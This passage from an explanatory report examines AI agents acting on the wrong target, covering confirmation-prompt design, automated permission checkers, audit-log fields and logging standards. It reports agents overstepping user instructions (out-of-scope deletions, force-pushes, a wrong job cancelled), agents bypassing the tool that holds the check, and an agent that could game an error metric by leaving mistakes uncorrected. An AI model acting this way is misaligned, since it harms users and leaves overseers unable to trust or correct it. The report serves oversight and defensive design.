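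Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the check blocked in the study.

The study didn't vary whether the prompt named its target, so it can't show whether naming it would have helped. The swapped commands were also clearly dangerous, while a wrong-target command often looks routine. For example, `kubectl delete namespace orders` wouldn't alarm an engineer who expects it to run on the test cluster.

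To stop a wrong action, a person has to read the prompt, recognise the problem and then refuse:

$$P(\text{stop}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{recognise} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{recognise}).$$

Naming the target mainly raises the middle term. This term is close to zero for the short delete command, because the prompt leaves out the cluster. Adding "production" could bring it close to one. But if only 5% of users still read the prompts late in a session, the new prompt would stop at most 5% of the mistakes.

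### When the prompt contains more

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of a named target in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, such as sending files or making purchases. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

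| What the prompt contained | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, with the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

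Adding the exact arguments, which include the target, lowered harmful approvals by 11.7 percentage points and took about seven seconds more. But each group had only 20 people. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about −1 to 24 points even if we treated every decision as independent, which overstates the precision.

The effect might be larger for actions aimed at the wrong target. Two-thirds of the harmful actions in the experiment were harmful because of something that happened earlier. In one scenario, the user wanted to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The prompt could name the right file and the right auditor without revealing that the file contained those rows. Hossain and colleagues don't give separate results for the first two prompts on actions that a reader could have judged from the arguments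 alone.

The volunteers were probably more alert than ordinary users, since half of what they saw was harmful. A user who sees one wrong target in several hundred prompts has much less reason to keep checking.

People may also approve an action they can see is outside the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Plain-language descriptions of the actions included the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%).

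Some of those approvals were reasonable. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, probably because it seemed useful, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People have less reason to approve an action aimed at the wrong target, since few would knowingly email the wrong Alex.

Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful in this study. Participants who first wrote their own rules about what the assistant could do saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that they were asked about. They may have approved so many because writing the rules made them feel protected. The groups are not strictly comparable, because these participants saw a prompt only where they had chosen to be asked, and Yan recruited some of them later.

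Clarifying questions can cause a similar problem. In an experiment with 180 participants, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) compared people's decisions with and without such questions. After an assistant asked questions, people spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept errors in the part of the decision the question had covered. If an agent asks which Alex the user means and then enters the wrong address, the user may therefore be less likely to notice. The final prompt should still include the address.

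People who check may still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents tested the code and looked at its output, but not in a way that would have revealed a hidden defect. A prompt should therefore include the decisive fact, so that the approver doesn't have to work out what to look for.

### Making people read the target

Experiments on computer security warnings suggest ways to get people to read them. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed people a request to install software, and for some of them changed the publisher's name from "Microsoft" to "Miicr0s0ft". Several designs kept the install button disabled until the user waited or did something, such as moving the mouse across the publisher's name or retyping it. The best designs reduced the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half.

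In another of their experiments, people dismissed the same dialog many times before essential information appeared in one of its fields. Those who saw the best designs were two to three times as likely to notice it as those who saw an ordinary dialog.

The follow-up study *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, measured the effect of repetition. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Repetition had no such effect with the two designs that made users interact with the changed field. This fits the hospital trial in which re-entering a patient's details prevented more errors than clicking. But both results come from short, artificial tasks, so they don't show what happens after months of daily use.

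An agent could similarly require the user to type "production" before a deletion. The user must be able to judge whether the text they type names the right target, so a bare identifier such as `3d2c42fb` would not be enough. Retyping is also annoying, as the researchers expected, and they suggest it for cases where a mistake would be particularly severe.

### What automated checkers miss

Automated checkers don't get bored, but they make other mistakes. The March version of Anthropic's check let through about nine of 52 real overreaching actions (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

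In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but classed general consent as permission for a specific act. For example, a user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) did not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch.

The check received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose. Anthropic removed the prose so that a claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned" could not sway the decision. A sentence naming the target would therefore have had no effect on the decision, but a cluster name inside the command would have reached the check.

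The check also didn't receive the results of earlier tool calls. If an agent cancelled "job abc123" and the user had never mentioned that job, the check could not distinguish an ID the agent had found in a list from one it had invented. Anthropic accepted this drawback, partly because including the agent's messages and the tool results had made the check worse at catching overreach.

The check did much worse on requests that left the permitted targets unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that 81.0% of overreaching actions went through. Some went through because the check never reviewed edits to files inside the project, but it also let through 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did review. The researchers chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

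A checker might lack information about the target or a rule about which targets the user allows, and a later experiment separates the two. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded actions by Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The products' own checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, meaning those that affected something the task did not permit. The researchers then gave the same actions to nine models, with different amounts of information.

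| What the checker received | Out-of-scope actions approved, no rule stated | Out-of-scope actions approved, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The results of earlier tool calls as well | 62% | 2% |
| The target's current details as well, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

Information about the target made almost no difference until the checker also had a rule to compare it with. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but didn't say whose files. A checker could see that a file belonged to a colleague and still have no reason to refuse. Once the request limited the deletion to the user's own files, the owner's name was enough for the checker to decide.

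When the command contained only an identifier, checkers needed tool results as well as the rule. Given the rule but no tool results, they approved 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, because a job number doesn't show who owns the job. They approved 4% when they also had the results. A stated target therefore helps a checker only if the checker can look it up.

These figures are probably better than real users would get. Yang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. A checker may also recognise a problem and approve the action anyway. Even with the rule stated, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always citing their small scale, limited scope or reversibility.

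Naming the target helps most when the user does it at the start. The three agents proposed out-of-scope actions in at most 3% of requests that named their targets directly, compared with 31% to 75% of the broadest requests.

By August, Anthropic's check had begun to look up some targets. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the check now receives the repository's current state. Before code leaves the user's computer, the check looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the content of the prompt matters most for those changes.

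### What a good prompt contains

Many confirmation prompts repeat the tool call. For example, AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* explains that in Amazon's service for building agents, the developer chooses which actions need confirmation, and the user then confirms or denies the call the agent has prepared. If the call leaves out the cluster, a prompt built from it will too.

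Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), design guidance from AWS, recommends that the prompt list the affected resources by their unique identifiers, explain the consequences, and make clear whether the user can undo them. The button should name the action, such as "Delete". Hossain and colleagues add that the prompt should quote the user's original instruction and take its details from the system's records instead of the agent's description. These recommendations fit the concerns of the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it.

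Together with the evidence on how agents choose targets, this suggests five things to include:

- **The resolved identifier**, next to a name that a person can recognise.
- **The environment**, looked up from the identifier just before the prompt appears.
- **The number of things affected**, sorted by type, such as sites or apps.
- **How the agent chose the target.** A job number that the user supplied needs less scrutiny than one the agent picked for its similar name, as in the "cancel my job" incident.
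- **The nearest alternative.** A user who is picturing Alex Chen is more likely to notice "Alex Kumar" if both names are in the prompt.

Cloudscape's guidance doesn't include the last two, and none of the experiments above tested them.

The Railway customer who deleted the wrong one of two volumes had a problem that such a prompt might have prevented. Suppose an agent had been doing the work, and the user had asked it to remove the spare volume so that the database could start. A typical prompt might look like this:

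```
Allow volumeDelete(volumeId: "7c1e04")?

[Allow]   [Deny]
```

A better one, with invented details, would be:

```
Delete 1 volume from PRODUCTION?

You asked:     "remove the spare volume so the database starts"
Volume:        pg-data-2 (7c1e04)
Contents:      41 GB, last written today at 09:12
How chosen:    the agent picked it from 2 attached volumes
Other match:   pg-data-1 (a90b3f), empty, never written
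Undo:          possible for 48 hours

[Delete pg-data-2]   [Choose pg-data-1]   [Cancel]
```

The first prompt gives the user no way to spot the mistake. The second shows that the supposed spare contains 41 GB and received data this morning, while the other volume is empty. The names alone would have been misleading, because "pg-data-2" sounds like the spare.

Software should fill in every line of the prompt it can from the service's own records. If the agent had written those lines at PocketOS, the prompt would probably have described a staging volume. The line on how the agent chose the target should also come from records, in this case the recorded tool calls. If a lookup fails, the prompt should display "environment unknown" instead of leaving the line out, since a missing line is easy to overlook.

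If a target check finds a mismatch, the system should block the command without asking a person to approve it, since a prompt would only add a chance that they click "Allow". Prompts are more useful when the records don't show which target is correct, as with the two volumes in production.

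## What should the log say about the target?

An audit log should identify what an action affected, but a copy of the command often doesn't. A useful record has separate fields for the target the agent named, the target software found when it looked up that name, and the target the action changed. Current rules and standards for agents' logs mostly leave these fields to developers.

### A log entry without the cluster

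Suppose an agent ran the short delete command while production was the current context. A simple log might contain this entry:

```
time:     2026-11-12 14:05:10
agent:    ops-agent
command:  kubectl delete namespace orders
result:   namespace "orders" deleted
```

The entry is accurate and includes every argument, but it would be the same whichever cluster the command reached. The next morning, customers can't place orders, and an investigator looks up the current context. An engineer switched it back to test at 16:00 the day before, so the lookup returns "test", and the investigator could easily conclude that the agent had nothing to do with the outage.

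An explicit identifier can also become useless after the action. Once a provider deletes a volume, it may no longer have a record of which environment the volume's ID belonged to. Software therefore has to look up what the identifier refers to before the action and store the result.

Here is a better entry, with invented details, from a company whose software looks up targets but doesn't yet block mismatches:

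```
time:             2026-11-12 14:05:10
requested by:     m.okafor, "clear out the test copy of orders"
agent:            ops-agent
command:          kubectl delete namespace orders
stated target:    orders, test cluster         (agent, 14:05:08)
resolved target:  orders, production cluster   (target check, 14:05:09)
executed target:  orders, production cluster   (production server, 14:05:10)
object ID:        5f0c91
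```

The investigator can now find the mistake without knowing the current context. The object ID distinguishes this namespace from any later one with the same name. Surapani and colleagues also treat the target as a separate element of a tool call, alongside the operation and its arguments.

### Covered and recoverable actions

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between covered and recoverable actions. An action is covered if the log contains any information about it, but recoverable only if the log contains enough to reconstruct what happened. In the paper's example, a log records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so the call is covered but not recoverable.

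They measure the two properties separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Fidelity is the share of the necessary fields that survive, averaged over the $n$ actions that do appear. Write $F_i$ for the fields needed to reconstruct action $i$ and $\hat{F}_i$ for the fields that the log preserves. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|F_i \cap \hat{F}_i|}{|F_i|}.$$

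Suppose that reconstructing a deletion takes five fields: the time, the operation, the namespace, the cluster and the result. The first log entry above has all of them except the cluster. A log of 1,000 deletions recorded this way would have 100% coverage and 80% fidelity, but nobody could tell from it which deletions reached production.

A high average can therefore hide the loss of a decisive field. Nian and colleagues' main proposition is that if a rule depends on a certain field, and that field is missing from every log entry that could supply it, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. They call such a rule undecidable, and acknowledge that the result isn't deep, since it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable".

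The rule "no deletions in production" depends on both the operation and the environment. If the log never includes the environment, the company can't tell whether an agent broke the rule, no matter how many entries the log has. No later analysis can recover the environment if it left no trace, so a company that adopts the rule in December may be unable to check what its agents did in November.

The proposition doesn't apply if another entry supplies the environment. However, an earlier entry showing which environment the agent selected doesn't prove where a later deletion ran. If the log shows that the agent selected production at 13:00, for example, an engineer could still have switched to test in another window before the deletion at 14:05.

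The environment may also be missing from only some entries. Suppose a log contains 39 deletions on test and one that doesn't name a cluster. A reader still can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, because the unlabeled deletion might have been on production. If one of the other 39 had been on production, the agent would have broken the rule regardless of where the unlabeled deletion happened.

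Nian and colleagues argue that recording actions before they run takes little time. A program that two of them helped build intercepted 1,000 consecutive tool calls and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. In the slowest 1% of calls, it added more than 23.1 milliseconds. They put the typical wait for a language model at 1 to 30 seconds.

The 8.3 milliseconds covered extracting text from the arguments, sending it to a checking program and back, classifying the risk, and applying the company's rules. The program also signs its records, but signing isn't in the list of timed steps, and the paper doesn't describe any lookup of the target. Asking a cloud provider which environment a volume belongs to would add to the delay.

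Writing the record seems to take very little time. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for a detailed log with protection against tampering. They were testing their own software on synthetic workloads.

### Three fields from three writers

The agent should record the stated target, the target check should record the resolved target, and the service that carries out the action should record the executed target. If the agent recorded all three, it could repeat the same mistake in each. The PocketOS agent, for instance, would probably have recorded "staging" as all three targets.

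When different writers fill in the log's fields, a mismatch between the fields helps locate the fault. In these examples, the user asked the agent to delete `orders` on the test cluster.

| Stated | Resolved | Executed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Production | Production | The agent was wrong about the context, and nothing blocked the command. |
| Test | Test | Production | Someone switched the context after the lookup, or the lookup and the command used different settings. |
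| Test | Production | Test | The lookup used outdated records, or the context changed in time to prevent an error. |
| Test | Production | None | The target check blocked the command, or the command failed. |
| None | None | Production | The agent bypassed the tool that contains the check. |
| Production | Production | Production | The agent misunderstood the request. |

The right repair depends on the explanation. A company that often finds a correct lookup followed by a deletion on production should include the cluster's name in the command. A company whose lookups are often wrong should correct its inventory first, because a stricter check would only block more good commands.

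In the last row, the fields match but name the wrong target. Only the user's request reveals the error, so the log should include the request.

NHIMG's *How should security teams prevent AI agents from attacking the wrong target?*, an undated guide from a security training site, recommends logging the claimed, verified and execution targets as separate values. It also recommends verifying the target through a source the agent can't influence.

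Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder similarly separates the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the change that resulted. It also records whether the environment was development, staging or production. The researchers planted a wrong-environment failure in a synthetic log and searched for the entry that explained it. A text search for "staging" returned the relevant entry and an irrelevant one, while a search of the environment field returned only the relevant one. This was a single query on an invented incident, so it illustrates the benefit more than it measures it. One recorder also writes all the fields, so they are less independent than fields written by three separate sources.

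Approvals should name their target too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The firm's policy requires each approval to name the recipient and the attachment, and a separate authorisation server stores the approvals. For one email to a press address, the agent's log shows that the user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server has no matching approval. The click shows only that someone using that account confirmed something, not that they approved sending that attachment to that address.

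### Actions that never reach the log

Many proposals for agents' logs focus on tampering. One common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone edits an entry, the codes no longer match, which makes the log tamper-evident. But a hash chain can't reveal an action that was never logged.

Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories with identical logs. Suppose an agent's log contains two deletions, both on the test cluster. In the first history, those are the agent's only deletions. In the second, the agent also deleted a production namespace through a direct web request that never reached the log. The log passes every test for tampering in both histories. Any method that reads only this log must give the same answer for both, but the agent followed the rule "no deletions in production" only in the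 first. The method therefore can't certify that the agent followed the rule.

Proving a violation takes less evidence than proving compliance. One reliable record of a production deletion shows that the agent broke the rule, even if half the log is missing. To show that the agent followed the rule, a company needs evidence that would have revealed any production deletion.

Zhao and colleagues propose a second record that neither the agent nor the team running it controls. In the email case, the agent's log is signed and intact and contains three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. They also cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

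In the Kubernetes example, the company could compare the agent's log with each cluster's record of deletions. The agent should have its own account so that the record shows which deletions it made. In the email example, the gateway's record doesn't establish who sent the fourth email, because a person might have sent it from the account the agent used.

The second record helps only if every relevant action must pass through the system that keeps it. Zhao and colleagues' proofs also assume that this system records events accurately. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it.

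### Counting wrong targets in a log

The hospitals' retract-and-reorder measure counts orders that a doctor cancels and soon places for another patient. Spector and colleagues extend it to other mistakes by looking at which part of the order changed. If the patient changed, the doctor probably placed the first order for the wrong patient, and if only the dose changed, the original dose was probably wrong.

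Cancellations alone would be a poor measure of wrong-target errors. Of 385,965 orders that clinicians cancelled within 30 minutes, only 3.0% were wrong-patient events. In another 29.0%, the clinician re-entered the order for the same patient with some other detail changed.

A similar measure could work for agents. As a proposal, which still needs testing, a company could count a likely wrong-target action when both of these things happen:

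- An agent acts on one target, and the agent or its user undoes the action within 24 hours.
- Within 30 minutes of undoing it, the agent or the user repeats the action on a different target, with nothing else changed.

The time limits are starting guesses. In Spector and colleagues' data, clinicians took an average of 1.4 minutes to re-enter an order after cancelling it, so the second limit can be short. The first should probably be longer than in hospitals, because a user may not look at an agent's work until the end of the day. The hospital measure excludes computer-generated orders. A company measuring agents can't exclude computer-generated actions, but it could exclude fixed scripts and bulk jobs.

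The following invented log shows what the measure would catch and miss.

| Log entries | What really happened | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 share launch plan with Alex Kumar; 09:04 remove Kumar's access; 09:05 share it with Alex Chen | The agent chose the wrong Alex. | Yes, correctly |
| 10:10 turn on new checkout page in test; 10:40 turn it off; 10:42 turn it on in production | The team planned a trial before the release. | Yes, wrongly |
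| 11:00 move launch review to Tuesday; 11:03 move it back; 11:04 move it to Wednesday | The agent chose the right meeting but the wrong day. | No, correctly |
| 13:00 email price list to Kumar; 13:06 email it to Chen | The agent chose the wrong Alex, and nobody could recall the email. | No, wrongly |
| 15:00 close ticket 812 | The user meant ticket 821, and nobody noticed. | No, wrongly |

The measure counts two events, one of which is a real error, and misses two of the three wrong-target actions. The proportions in a real log would differ, but the measure would still miss the same kinds of error. The company could reduce false alarms by asking users about a sample of the counted events and then excluding common patterns such as planned trials. It could try to catch misdirected emails by looking for the same attachment sent to two people with similar names, though some users will have meant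 to write to both.

These blind spots make the measure better for comparisons than for estimating the true error rate. A company could randomly give half its agents a target check and compare the counts. Even then, the count would fall if users became less likely to notice mistakes. The company shouldn't reward agents for a low count, because an agent could lower its count by leaving its mistakes uncorrected.

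The measure depends on the log containing the full target. Suppose an agent starts a program on the production cluster by mistake, stops it, and starts it on the test cluster. If the log omits the cluster, the two start commands are identical, and the correction looks like an ordinary retry.

### What rules and standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues explain that this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. They point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. This leaves open whether the record of a deletion must include the cluster. Whether the article covers an agent depends on the agent's use or the product it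 is part of.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still consulting on a possible project. In the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a way that others can verify, and how to connect each action to a human's authorisation. The draft imposes no requirements and doesn't mention a field for the target.

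The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

Two other documents are more specific. Zhao and colleagues report that a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven fields as the minimum for an agent's audit record. These include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, asks developers to log those arguments too. That would identify the recipient of most emails, but not the cluster affected by the short kubectl command, because the command doesn't name it.

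OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for recording its operations. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two fields in every record of a model call: the name of the operation and the provider of the model. The messages, which can include the arguments of tool calls, are optional. The `server.address` field holds the address of the server running the model. An investigator could easily mistake it for the address of the server that the agent acted on.

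OpenTelemetry also defines a separate field for the parameters passed to a tool call. For the short delete command, this field would contain the namespace but not the cluster. OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development, so a company that wants its logs to include resolved targets can add its own field for now.

Other guidance for agent developers often lists inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes to record. A developer could include the executed target in the outcome, but could also reasonably store only the message `namespace "orders" deleted`.

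### The privacy cost

A log of targets can reveal personal information, such as whom an employee writes to, which customer accounts they open and, if an agent books their appointments, which clinic they attend. OpenTelemetry warns that message histories are likely to contain personal data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits how much personal data organisations collect, but don't work out a solution.

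Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second record keep only the fields needed to check the rule, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept. To check "no deletions in production", for example, an auditor needs the environment but not the name of any customer. To check that an agent emails only colleagues, the auditor needs the part of each address after the @ sign. The proposed wrong-target measure only has to detect that two recipients differ, so a consistent code for each person would be enough, but an investigator checking whether the agent wrote to the right Alex needs the name.

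Encryption can restrict access to such details without removing them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key. If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the company can hand over only those three keys, which can't decrypt the rest. But the company also holds a master key for each batch of events, and a court could order it to hand that over. The time of each event and the name of the tool also stay readable, so a developer who wants to protect recipients should keep identifying details out of those fields.
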